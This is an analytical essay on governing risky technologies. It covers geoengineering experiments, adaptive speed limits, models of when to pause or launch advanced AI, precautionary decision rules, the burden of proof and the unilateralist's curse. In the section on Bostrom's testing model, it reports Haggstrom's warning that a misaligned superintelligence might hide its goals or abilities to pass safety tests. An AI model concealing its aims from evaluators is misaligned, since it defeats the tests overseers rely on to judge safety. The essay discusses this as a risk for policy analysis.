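If waiting meant a loss of 5 instead of 10, a 20% chance of learning the truth would be enough to justify it. If the chance of disaster were 10% instead of 20%, the chance of learning the truth would have to be 90%, because most of the time the delay would only confirm that the technology was safe.

Waiting can also close off options. Patients die, engineers move to other work, and a government that could have set the rules may lose its influence. Arrow and Fisher's result depends on information arriving while people wait. If they can learn only by trying the technology, a small trial may keep more options open than a complete stop.

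### A stop that blocks its own evidence

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting a little sunlight back into space. Scientists most often discuss spraying sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it forms reflective particles. Volcanoes do this naturally, and the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the world by about half a degree Celsius over the following year. But people would have to keep spraying for decades, and scientists don't know enough about the effects on rainfall and ozone. If people stopped suddenly while greenhouse gas levels were still high, temperatures would rise quickly, so geoengineering could become hard to give up, as Collingridge feared.

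For years most climate scientists avoided the subject of solar geoengineering, partly because they feared that talk of a cheap remedy would weaken efforts to cut emissions. Paul Crutzen, who had won a Nobel Prize for work on ozone, broke the taboo in 2006 with an essay calling for research on sulphur injections. Some colleagues had opposed publishing it. Many more papers followed, but nearly all used computer models or data from volcanoes.

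Researchers at Harvard planned to go further with a project called SCoPEx. A balloon would release up to about 2 kilograms of particles at a height of 20 kilometres and measure how they behaved. The first flight, planned for Sweden in June 2021, would only have tested the equipment. The Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people of the region, objected along with Swedish environmental groups, and the project's advisory committee recommended postponing the flight. Harvard ended the project in 2024 without releasing anything.

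If critics oppose deploying geoengineering because its effects are too uncertain, and also oppose the experiments that would reduce the uncertainty, the uncertainty can justify the stop indefinitely. Small experiments would not settle everything, though. Alan Robock and colleagues argued in *A Test for Geoengineering?* (2010) that weather varies so much that measuring the effect on climate would require years of deployment at nearly full scale. SCoPEx, for example, could have shown how particles clump together, but not how they would affect the monsoon.

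Opponents' better argument for restricting research is that it leads to deployment, because it creates experts and companies with an interest in continuing and makes the idea seem normal. In 2022 the political scientist Frank Biermann and other scholars proposed an international agreement under which governments would ban outdoor experiments, refuse patents and stop funding the technology's development. They also thought no existing institution could govern it fairly.

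We can adapt the earlier example to this dispute. Suppose a critic puts the chance of disaster at 40%. Going ahead now is then worth −16, so without further evidence the critic would leave the technology alone, which is worth 0. Research has a 70% chance of revealing the truth, and is worth 0.7 × 0.6 × 30 = 12.6 if people act on the results. But there is a chance s that research creates so much momentum that someone deploys whatever the results say, which is worth −22. Research is worth doing when

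12.6(1 − s) > 22s

or when s is below about 36%. The dispute therefore depends less on how dangerous geoengineering is than on whether people would accept bad news about it.

History offers examples of both outcomes. The Manhattan Project continued after its leaders learned that Germany had no bomb. Swedish scientists studied the design of nuclear weapons for years, but Sweden never built one. A publicly funded experiment with 2 kilograms of particles seems unlikely to create a 36% chance of unwanted deployment, but a company whose investors profit only if governments buy its cooling service is more worrying.

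By 2026 governments had moved in opposite directions. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency had committed about £57 million to research on cooling the climate, including small outdoor experiments, while Tennessee and Florida had banned releasing substances into the air to change the weather or the climate. The startup Stardust Solutions raised $60 million in 2025 to develop reflective particles. A taboo that stops universities but not private companies could leave the public with less evidence without preventing deployment.

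### Limiting speed instead of stopping

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a technology that people learn about in two ways. They *learn by doing* when they discover its effects by building or using more of it, and *learn by waiting* when they discover its effects as time passes while its scale stays fixed. Some facts may require both. A drug that harms one patient in 10,000 after five years would probably look safe in a ten-year trial of 500 people, and also in a one-month trial of a million people.

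In the model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology that is either good or bad for society. It can't reverse any increase. The company knows at least as much as the regulator, but it cares too little about harms or gains too much from success. The regulator could tax the technology, cap its total scale, or set an *adaptive speed limit*, which caps how far the company may scale up in each period. The regulator sets this limit at the scale it would choose if it ran the technology itself, and adjusts the limit as evidence arrives. The company is free to act as it likes below the limit.

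Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this policy gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know what the company will learn or exactly what it wants. In the worst case, the company knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, and the regulator can do no better than choose the path itself. If the company knows more, it may go slower than the cap, but this will not make society worse off.

An invented example shows why. Suppose a bad technology would do society 100 units of harm and a good one would bring 40 units of benefit, and the company gets all the benefit but bears only half the harm. The company will want to expand if it thinks the chance of harm is below 44%, but expanding is better for society only if the chance is below 29%. If private evidence convinces the company that the chance is 50%, it will slow down without being told to, which is also better for society. If it thinks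 the chance is 35%, it will want to expand when it shouldn't. So the regulator only needs to prevent the company from going too fast.

Among policies with this guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is also the only one the regulator would have no reason to abandon later, provided the number of possible scales is finite. If a policy taxed the company less as it scaled up, for example, the regulator would later do better by removing that reward, since the company might then stop earlier. A company that expected this would not believe the original promise.

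These results depend on the company being more willing to take risks than society is. Some companies are not, such as a drug company that would be sued for side effects but earn little from preventing an epidemic. The model also has only one company, so no competitor can overtake it while it waits, and the regulator can observe the technology's scale and enforce the cap perfectly. Koh and Sanguanmoo do not settle where the cap should be or who should set it.

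In 2023 an open letter asked AI developers to pause the largest experiments, partly so that people could learn more about the risks. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the letter seems premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and scaling them up has taught people a great deal. They have a fair point about learning by doing, but a risk that turned out well may still have been a bad one to take. As with recombinant DNA, years without a disaster are only weak evidence that there was no danger.

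### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom's paper on superintelligence starts with a choice between launching now and never launching. The average person alive has about 40 years left. He assumes that a safe superintelligence would cure ageing, so that everyone would die at the rate of healthy people in their early twenties, about 0.07% a year. They would then live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives people more expected years of life when

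(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

or when x is below about 97%. If life expectancy rose only from 40 to 60 years, the threshold would be 33%.

He then lets people delay the launch. Safety research removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk each year, while people continue to die of other causes at a constant 2.5% a year. It follows from his equations that waiting is worthwhile as long as

yearly fall in risk > 2.5% × (1 − current risk) − 0.07%

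The right-hand side is roughly the chance that someone will die during the year and so miss a launch that would have succeeded. At a risk of 50%, it is about 1.2 percentage points. The table shows the best delays according to his formula.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | None | None | 17 years |
| 1% | None | None | 31 years |
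| 5% | None | 8.8 years | 21 years |
| 10% | 0.7 years | 9.4 years | 15 years |
| 20% | 3.2 years | 7.3 years | 10 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

The best delay is longest when safety research progresses at an intermediate rate. If research is very slow, people die during the wait while the risk barely falls. If it is very fast, it soon removes most of the risk, and there is little reason to wait longer. The risk can still be high at the best time to launch. If it starts at 50% and falls by 5% of its current level each year, the best time is after 8.8 years, when launching would still have a 32% chance of killing everyone.

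Assuming a constant death rate makes short delays look more harmful than they are. At 2.5% a year, about 200 million people would die in the first year, but the true number is about 60 million, because most people's risk of dying is lower now and rises as they age. With the true rate, a 50% risk would have to fall by only about 0.3 percentage points a year to justify waiting, instead of 1.2. The difference shrinks over longer delays as the people alive today get older.

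Bostrom also considers a case in which safety research speeds up once developers have the finished system. Progress is then very rapid for weeks or months, fast for about another year, moderate for several years and very slow after that. In this case, the best delay after the system exists is often a few months or a few years.

Another version adds tests, making it a model of option value. The finished system's risk is unknown, and seven levels from 1% to 99% are equally likely, so the average is initially 50%. A system with risk r fails a test with probability r. If we ignore improvements between tests, one pass lowers the average to about 20%, and one failure raises it to about 80%. People then do better by following a rule for responding to results than by fixing a launch date. Bostrom points out that testing helps only if they are willing to act on the results.

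The tests may also mislead them. Haggstrom warns that a misaligned superintelligence (one whose goals conflict with human interests) may understand its situation well enough to hide its goals or abilities. If so, some of the most dangerous systems would pass, and passing would be much weaker evidence of safety than it is in the model.

### Objections to counting only existing people

Haggstrom objects that Bostrom measures what is good for people mostly by the length and quality of their lives and largely ignores what they want. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. Like Ord, he thinks most people in the world should agree before anyone builds superintelligence, and he criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

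Bostrom thinks the effects of people's concern for their families roughly cancel out, because old people may accept a later launch to protect their grandchildren, while young people may want an earlier one to save their parents. Haggstrom points out that this argument covers only relatives who are already alive.

The model also treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to a certainty that 97% of people die and the rest live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option monstrous, even though it leaves survivors who could have descendants. Bostrom has replied that the 97% threshold shows only when life expectancy rises, not what risk is acceptable, and that later versions of the model add some of the missing considerations. He also thinks that killing people deliberately may be morally different from letting a technology proceed, even if the expected deaths are equal.

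When critics said that people do care about future generations, he answered that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on people who might live thousands of years later. That is true, but someone can care less about future people and still care whether there will be any. Even slight concern changes the result. In the case with an initial risk of 50% and 5% progress a year, people willing to give up a tenth of their own expected years for later generations could wait about 22 years instead of 8.8, and the risk at launch would fall from 32% to about 16%.

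The best delay also depends on the assumed life extension of 1,400 years, which some critics call arbitrary. Raising the figure to a million years would only shorten the best delay in the same case from 8.8 years to 8.2, while lowering it to 60 years would lengthen the delay to about 30. The important assumptions are that superintelligence would cure ageing at all and that nearly everyone alive would get the treatment.

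People might also live much longer without superintelligence, which Bostrom agrees would justify longer delays. He calculates that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years would expose them to about as much risk of death as waiting less than 10 years does now. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. Someone who thinks it likely within 20 or 30 years has a selfish reason to wait.

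### Whether to pause early or late

Bostrom favours a late pause, but Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, finds that earlier months of a pause are usually worth more. The model covers the period between the arrival of AI that can fully automate software engineering and the arrival of AI that outperforms top experts at nearly all mental work. In the model, this period lasts 18 months at full speed and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Those figures come from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from measurements.

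Gan separates the danger of operating a model from the danger of building a stronger one. A pause removes the second danger while it lasts, but the first continues. Each month of safety research removes about 8% of all later risk. Another month of waiting therefore helps when

share of later risk removed × risk still ahead > risk of waiting

At the start, the existing model is fairly safe and nearly all the risk is still ahead, so the left-hand side is about 50 times the right. Later, the existing model is more dangerous and less risk remains to be reduced. With the usual amount of safety research, waiting does more harm than good after about month 16.

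A later pause can be better if safety research becomes more productive as AI improves, and if early safety results do not apply to newer models. The table shows Gan's results for a 12-month pause in which developers switch from improving AI to safety research.

| Productivity of safety research at the end | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk if it starts in the best month |
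|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

A much later start is worthwhile only with both changes together, and even then it gains three percentage points. Starting too late could lose far more than that, because three quarters of the danger at full speed comes in the last three months.

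The two models differ less than they seem to. In Gan's model, a pause at month 0 begins when developers already have AI that can automate software engineering, so favoring such a pause doesn't imply that they should have stopped in 2023. The remaining difference is whether research on those systems would still apply to their successors.

Both models also depend on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Gan considers a regulator that promises to keep the risk below about 1.6% a month per company and to delay AI by no more than 12 months. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can keep both promises. At 69% or more, one policy can keep both. Developers would spend a year using all their computing power for safety research, then follow the original development schedule a year late while still using all their spare computing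 power for safety. At 69%, this would leave an 8% chance of catastrophe, and customers would lose about 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can make things worse, because people spend longer exposed to dangerous models. In one of Gan's calculations, a rule that stretches the 18 months to 30 by limiting research on better AI would in that case raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. How much safety research helps would therefore be one of the most useful things to learn early in a pause.

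### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. If it exempted national security, AI work might move from companies to the military, with less public oversight and more emphasis on destructive uses. The tools used to enforce a strict pause might also help a government become totalitarian. And people might keep postponing the end of the pause. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group will have its own reasons to wait a few more decades.

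He prefers that a leading developer slow down and use up its own lead, which needs no enforcement, but he estimates the current lead at only a few months. Most of his warnings apply to particular kinds of pause. An international agreement that also covered military work, for example, would avoid the first problem but worsen the second, because it would need stricter enforcement.

Bostrom also shares Wiblin's worry that AI might advance unusually fast after a pause. The cause would be *overhang*, the computing power and better methods that accumulate while nobody is allowed to use them to build stronger AI. People would have had no chance to get used to the intermediate systems. In an extreme case, a pause might last until someone could build dangerous AI on an ordinary home computer, and governments could no longer control it.

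In Gan's scenario, computing power doubles every six months, and quadrupling it makes research twice as fast. A developer that stopped for a year would therefore resume research at twice its earlier speed. It would still reach each level of AI later than if it had never stopped, but would have less time at each level to find problems.

In the model, faster progress after a pause can lower the risk. Even if safety research achieved nothing, a 12-month pause at the start would lower the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, because the developer would wait with a fairly safe AI system and then pass quickly through the dangerous ones. A pause that began after about month 13 would raise the chance. The model assumes that building a stronger system is equally dangerous however quickly developers do it. If haste makes each step more dangerous, as it probably does when testers have less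 time, an early pause could also increase the risk.

Regulators could also limit the overhang by controlling the speed of development after the pause. According to Gan, a developer that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computing power, instead of half, to follow the original schedule. It could use the rest for safety research or to serve customers. An adaptive speed limit that rises gradually could have the same effect. Governments could also restrict chip production during the pause, as Ord suggests. A long pause might reduce production anyway, since developers would need fewer chips for training, though they would still buy chips to serve customers.

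Better methods are harder to control than chips, because researchers can develop them on small computers and keep them secret. If a regulator limits only computing power, developers with better methods could still make a sudden jump in capability when the pause ends. To prevent this, the regulator would have to limit how capable each new model may be, which requires reliable tests of capability.

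## Choosing a decision rule when the probabilities are disputed

People can estimate a technology's risk as carefully as possible and still disagree, as the concerned group and the sceptics did in the 2024 study of AI risk. Someone who has to act before the dispute ends needs a decision rule, and the usual rules can lead to opposite choices on the same facts.

### One choice under three rules

Suppose a technology is either dangerous or safe, and nobody knows which. The values are invented.

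| Choice | If dangerous | If safe |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | −100 | +20 |
| Refrain | 0 | 0 |

The *expected value* of a choice is the sum of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If p is the chance that the technology is dangerous, proceeding has the higher expected value when

20(1 − p) − 100p > 0

which is true when p is below one in six, or about 17%.

*Maximin* means choosing the act whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst result of proceeding is −100 and the worst result of refraining is 0, so a person who follows maximin refrains.

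*Minimax regret* means choosing the act whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is the gap between what people get and the best they could have got in the same circumstances. Proceeding has a regret of 100 if the technology is dangerous, and refraining has a regret of 20 if it is safe, so this rule also favours refraining.

Neither of these cautious rules uses p, which makes them attractive when people can't agree on its value. But they give the same answer whether the chance of danger is 50% or one in a billion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives an example in which one option yields 7 or 6 and another yields 15 or 5. A person who follows maximin takes the first option to avoid the 5, even if the second has a 99% chance of yielding 15.

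Expected value can still guide a decision when the disputed probabilities all fall on the same side of the threshold for proceeding. If everyone's estimate of p is between 1% and 10%, below the threshold of one in six, they can agree to proceed without settling the exact number. In the AI study, the sceptics' 0.12% and the concerned group's 20% fall on opposite sides of that threshold, so their dispute affects the decision.

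Treating unknown possibilities as equally likely doesn't solve the problem, because the probabilities then depend on how the possibilities are divided. If the possibilities are "safe" and "dangerous", danger has a 50% chance, so people should refrain. But someone who has learned nothing new about the technology could divide "safe" into six outcomes and get a one-in-seven chance of danger, which is low enough to proceed.

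Some decision rules fall between expected value and maximin. Insurance is a familiar example. Most people would rather lose $20 for certain than take a 1% chance of losing $1,980, although the gamble's expected loss is only $19.80. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes two reasons for this kind of caution: people may dislike not knowing the probabilities, or they may think bad outcomes deserve extra weight even when the probabilities are known. The paper argues that the second reason is the better basis for precaution, and that it can support giving the worst case more weight without considering only the worst case. For example, if we treated danger as twice as likely as we thought it was, we would proceed only when p was below one in twelve.

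### When refraining could also end in disaster

In the first table, nothing terrible can happen if people refrain. Suppose there is also a chance of a disaster that only this technology could prevent, such as a pandemic that no existing medicine could stop.

| Choice | If dangerous | If safe | If needed to prevent a disaster | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | −100 | +20 | +20 | −100 | 100 |
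| Refrain | 0 | 0 | −150 | −150 | 170 |

Under both cautious rules, the better choice is now to proceed. Neither rule depends on how likely the new disaster is, so even a one-in-a-billion chance of it would reverse the result. Under the expected-value rule, a 1% chance that the technology will be needed raises the highest acceptable chance of danger only from 16.7% to 17.9%.

The two cautious rules can also disagree. If the preventable disaster did 90 units of harm instead of 150, maximin would favour refraining, because its worst outcome would be −90, compared with −100 for proceeding. Minimax regret would favour proceeding, because refraining could lead to the larger regret of 110, which is the 90 units of harm plus the missed gain of 20. Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret as a guide to precaution because it gives some weight to lost benefits. The philosopher Sven Ove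 Hansson prefers maximin because he thinks taking precautions means avoiding the worst case.

Anyone who uses a worst-case rule has to decide which possibilities belong in the table, and that decision may matter more than the choice between the rules. An opponent of a technology can leave out the third column, and a supporter can always imagine a disaster that the technology might prevent.

### Weak and strong precaution

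Environmental lawyers and diplomats use the name *precautionary principle* for several rules of very different strength. Governments adopted a weak version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, agreeing that "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. This version only rules out one argument for proceeding, that nobody has proved the technology dangerous. It doesn't determine which option to choose in the tables above.

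The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers, officials and activists wrote in 1998, is stronger. It calls for precautionary measures when an activity threatens health or the environment, even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. A European conference on the seas went further, declaring that if an activity's worst case is serious enough, "even a small amount of doubt" about its safety is sufficient to stop it.

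In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) rejects the strong version and accepts the weak one, which he calls a truism, but a useful one because some people do demand certainty before acting. In one survey, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until we are sure it is a problem.

He objects that the strong version forbids every course of action, including doing nothing. In the second table, proceeding might do 100 units of harm and refraining might do 150, so a rule against any course that might end in disaster forbids both.

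One of his real examples is arsenic in American drinking water. In 2001 the government was considering lowering the legal limit from 50 parts per billion to 10. Each year, the lower limit would cost more than $200 million and might save over a hundred lives, or as few as five. But the head of the Environmental Protection Agency said the cost of removing arsenic had already forced some water companies to close, and their customers had then dug wells with even worse water. Someone who wants to avoid every possible risk of death therefore can't choose either limit.

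Sunstein argues that strong precaution gives no guidance, and that many people think it does because they notice only some of the risks. People mind losing what they have more than missing a gain, they tend to think of nature as harmless, and vivid dangers come to mind more easily.

### Making precaution consistent

The economist Alan Randall replies that most versions of the principle apply only to serious threats, and that the harms of regulating and not regulating are seldom equal. The first part of this reply is not enough by itself because, as Steel points out in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, a minimum standard of evidence doesn't remove the contradiction if the harm from the precaution also meets the standard.

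According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner would instead allow maximin only when nobody can reliably estimate the probabilities, the decision-makers care little about gains beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees, the options it rejects have unacceptable possible outcomes, and all the outcomes considered are realistic.

These conditions could hold in the first table, if the people choosing were content with 0. They don't hold in the second, because refraining no longer guarantees an acceptable minimum. Gardiner's rule therefore avoids Sunstein's contradiction only because it doesn't apply to the second table.

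Steel thinks this makes the rule too easy. His version of the conditions is stricter than the encyclopedia's and requires a precaution that has very small downsides and is sure to prevent catastrophe. Nearly any sensible rule would favour such a precaution, so this case does not show which rule to use when the conditions are relaxed. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) objects that Gardiner's rule doesn't match our intuitions even about the core cases, and that a handful of different practices from navigation do better.

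Steel's solution is to require that precautions be proportionate, by which he means *consistent* and *efficient*. A precaution is consistent if the principle used to justify it doesn't also forbid it, and efficient if it is the cheapest of the consistent precautions.

Consistency often depends on what options are available. Suppose people could also proceed slowly with safeguards.

| Choice | If dangerous | If safe | If needed to prevent a disaster | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
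|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | −100 | +20 | +20 | −100 | 100 |
| Refrain | 0 | 0 | −150 | −150 | 170 |
| Proceed slowly with safeguards | −10 | +15 | +15 | −10 | 10 |

A rule against risking a loss of 100 or more forbids the first two choices but permits the third. Maximin and minimax regret also favour the third, and it has a higher expected value than simply proceeding if the chance of danger is above about 5%. These results assume that the safeguards work, but people often disagree about whether they do.

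If no such option exists, Steel would keep the same standard of harm but require stronger evidence before the principle applies, raising the standard of evidence only as far as needed to get a consistent answer. If experiments suggested that the technology was dangerous, while the disaster it might prevent was only speculative, people could require experimental evidence and refrain. If the evidence for both dangers were equally good, this method would not justify either choice. Steel accepts that precaution sometimes doesn't justify any choice. He says that if no version of the principle could consistently have recommended invading Iraq in 2003, people could not have justified the invasion as a precaution.

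He also defends precaution with historical evidence. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he reviewed cases in which governments had supposedly been too cautious and found that many involved no regulation, while most of the others involved mild, easily reversed measures, such as a warning label on saccharin. Delays in responding to real dangers had often done serious, lasting harm. Most of these cases come from environmental and health regulation, though, and precaution can also do harm, as the deaths from closing reactors in Germany show.

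### Whether AI meets the conditions

Gardiner's first condition is the easiest for AI to meet. In a later paper, *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, Sunstein argues that people sometimes can't assign probabilities to outcomes they can imagine, and that this may be true of some problems raised by AI. But he warns that trying to eliminate the worst case may impose high costs, create uncertain new risks, or prevent "miracles", meaning extraordinarily large possible benefits.

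The other conditions depend on whose assumptions we accept.

| Condition | Assumptions on which AI meets it | Assumptions on which it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Further gains matter little | Future generations count, and a pause only postpones most benefits | As in Bostrom's model, only people alive now count, and many would die waiting for a cure for ageing |
| Refraining guarantees an acceptable minimum | Every capable developer stops, and life continues much as it is | Others continue, or enforcing the pause leads to totalitarian government |
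| The catastrophe is realistic | Developers may be unable to control much more capable systems | The argument for losing control depends on steps with almost no support |

Maximin therefore gives a stronger argument for a temporary pause that every developer observes than for a permanent ban or for one country stopping alone. A permanent ban could give up enormous benefits, and a country that stops alone can't guarantee that nobody else will build the dangerous system.

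Hopster writes that all scholars of the precautionary principle seem to agree that precaution requires a threat to be realistic rather than far-fetched. The same test should apply to the risks of restraint. Someone who takes the loss of control over AI seriously on the basis of theory and a few incidents should not demand much stronger evidence before considering that a rival might use AI to dominate others, or that a world government strong enough to enforce a ban might become a tyranny.

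If all these dangers are realistic, a rule against any course that might end in catastrophe forbids both racing and many kinds of pause. Anyone applying Steel's test would then have to look for an option like the one in the third row of the earlier table. Amodei's proposal to develop AI more slowly and use the time for safety work is one candidate. It would qualify only if the safety work made catastrophe too unlikely to count as a realistic outcome, and someone who doubts that developers can recognise a dangerous system would not accept that it could.

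### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is inconclusive, the side with the burden of proof usually loses. Suppose a regulator requires 95% confidence. If developers have to prove that a technology is safe, the regulator allows it only when the chance of danger is at most 5%. If critics have to prove that it is dangerous, the regulator stops it only when that chance is at least 95%. For any probability in between, the decision depends on which side has the burden of proof.

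With the values in the first table, a technology is worth developing if its chance of being dangerous is below about 17%. Putting the burden of proof on developers blocks some technologies worth having, those with a risk between 5% and 17%, for an expected loss of at most about 14 units per decision. Putting it on critics allows some that should be blocked, those with a risk between 17% and 95%, and the expected loss can reach about 94 units. If the possible harm were only 20 units, equal to the possible benefit, the largest expected loss would be the same under both rules. The case for putting the burden on developers is therefore strongest when the possible harm is much larger than the possible benefit.

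The standard of proof matters as much as who has to meet it. A regulator could ask developers for less than proof of absolute safety, which nobody can provide, though critics of precaution sometimes assume that this would be the standard. It could also divide the burden, requiring critics of a technology to give some evidence of serious harm before developers have to answer it. In toxicology, regulators often take a dose that seems harmless to animals and divide it by 100 to set a limit for people. This gives manufacturers a rule they can follow immediately, and regulators can replace it when better evidence arrives.

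The burden of proof also affects how much people learn about a technology's risks. Developers usually know more about their technology than anyone else, but they have a reason not to look for harm if they may sell it until somebody proves it harmful. Requiring them to show that it is safe gives them a reason to test it, as long as they think they can meet the standard.

People can shift the burden of proof without noticing. The engineers who warned against launching Challenger worked for Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's boosters. Robert Lund, the company's head of engineering, told the official inquiry that the company normally had to show NASA it was ready to fly, but on the evening before the launch it had to prove it was not ready. The engineers had worrying evidence but no proof, and their managers withdrew the warning.

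Who bears the burden of proof for a new technology often depends on how far its development and use have gone. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria put the burden on anyone who wants to make them. That is easier to demand while nobody sells anything made with them. Once millions of people use a product, its critics generally have to show why people should stop using it.

### When one actor is enough

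Each rule so far assumes a single decision-maker, but many technologies have several possible builders, and any of them can go ahead without the others' consent. Suppose ten actors could each take a harmful step. All ten want what is best for everyone, but each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging the step safe. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so there is about a 65% chance that at least one goes ahead.

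| Number of actors | Chance that somebody goes ahead if each has a 10% chance of error | The same if each has a 1% chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 5 | 41% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 39% |

When any member of a group can develop a technology alone, the person with the most favourable estimate of its value decides for everyone, and that estimate is likely to be too high. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the *unilateralist's curse* in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It can happen even if nobody is selfish and the group's estimates are not too optimistic on average. The same problem occurs in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth.

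One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859 for hunting. Many other people could have done so but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Joliot's decision to publish his fission results in 1939 had the same structure, whether or not it was a mistake.

Requiring everyone's consent creates the opposite problem. Suppose a step would be beneficial, but each of the ten actors can veto it and has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it harmful. There is about a 65% chance that at least one of them blocks it. Bostrom and colleagues cite as examples the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution, and treaties that come into force only when every signatory has ratified them.

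The two cases have the same arithmetic, but people can often correct a mistaken veto later. Suppose all ten actors make a new, independent judgement each year. After two years, the chance that someone has taken the harmful step rises to 88%. In the veto case, the chance that all ten have approved the beneficial step in the same year rises from 35% to 58%. Giving everyone a veto therefore makes more sense for steps that nobody can undo, such as releasing an organism that reproduces, than for steps that become much less useful if delayed.

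### Remedies for the curse

The simplest remedy is for the actors to share what they know before anyone acts. That may be impossible if they don't know who the others are or if the information is dangerous, and people who have seen the same evidence sometimes still disagree.

Actors can also correct for the curse without talking to each other. An actor's choice changes little if somebody else will take the step anyway, so the actor should ask how good the step is likely to be if everyone else has decided against it. Suppose the step is equally likely to be safe or harmful, and each actor judges correctly 90% of the time. An actor who judges it safe should be 90% sure that it is safe, but after learning that two others have independently judged it harmful, the actor should be 90% sure that it is harmful. In one of the paper's models, a lone actor should go ahead whenever the estimated value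 is above zero, while each of four actors should go ahead only if the estimate exceeds zero by at least the size of a typical error.

Another remedy is to defer to a group decision while still disagreeing with it. The paper's slogan is "comply in action, defy in thought". The group might follow an existing law or hold a vote. In the ten-actor example, the chance that a majority wrongly judges the step safe is about 1 in 7,000. The biologists who postponed experiments in 1974 used a version of this remedy by waiting for a meeting instead of each deciding alone.

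These figures are correct only if the actors' errors are independent. If all ten relied on the same safety report, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance of a mistake would be 10% with or without a vote. A vote therefore helps most when the actors form their opinions separately.

Bostrom and colleagues accept that their principle might have done harm if everyone had always followed it. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them would probably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, takes this as a concession that the historical record doesn't support the principle. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that successful dissent may be easier to remember than failures, and that people in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons, so that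 the curse partly corrected for their excessive caution. Neither suggestion establishes that unilateral action has done more harm than good, and the balance probably differs between leaking a document and releasing a pathogen.

People who agree to hold a vote still have to decide who can take part. If only those who can build a technology may vote, the result will favour building it, because some of the people who thought it was a bad idea never acquired the ability. Sweden, for example, would have had no say in a vote among countries with nuclear weapons. A vote among leading AI developers would similarly leave out researchers who refused to work on such systems. Including everyone affected would correct this bias and come closer to the consent that Ord and Haggstrom want before anyone builds superintelligence. But a larger electorate can't stop a builder who refuses to accept the result,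 and the paper suggests that a country determined to go ahead regardless should perhaps not get a vote.

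## Testing whether a historical case carries over to AI

Nobody can measure *r*, the chance that restraint on AI would hold, so people estimate it from older technologies. They may cite the biologists of 1974 if they expect developers to hold back, or the atomic bomb if they expect a race. Both cases resemble AI in some ways, so we need to know which resemblances affect *r*.

### What makes an analogy good

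An argument by analogy starts from similarities between two things and concludes that a further feature of one probably belongs to the other too. Extra similarities do not always strengthen the argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of microbes that live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which some scientists take as a sign that Mars could support simple life. Mars is freezing today but was warmer 3.5 billion years ago, so present-day Mars is more like Antarctica. But cold makes life harder, so the microbes are better evidence for life on the warmer Mars of the past, even though it was less like Antarctica.

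In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse distinguished two kinds of relation in an analogy. *Horizontal* relations are similarities between the two cases, such as Earth and Mars both orbiting the sun. *Vertical* relations connect features within one case, such as a planet's warmth and its ability to support life. Hesse thought an analogy was good only if the two cases shared observable features, those features helped cause the outcome in the known case, and nobody had shown that the new case lacked an essential property or cause.

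Her conditions are a little too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, including its colour and crooked path, and guessed that metal points would attract lightning too. He was right, although he knew of no causal link between those properties and attraction to metal points. Critics also point out that a difference can be essential to one conclusion and irrelevant to another. Paul Bartha's later account allows for both objections. The person making the argument has to state how the shared features are connected to the outcome in the old case, and no critical difference may break the same connection in the new one.

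In the history of technology, that connection nearly always has to be causal, because there are too few cases to establish a strong correlation. So anyone who thinks AI companies could pause because biologists did must first explain why the biologists paused.

### How policymakers choose analogies

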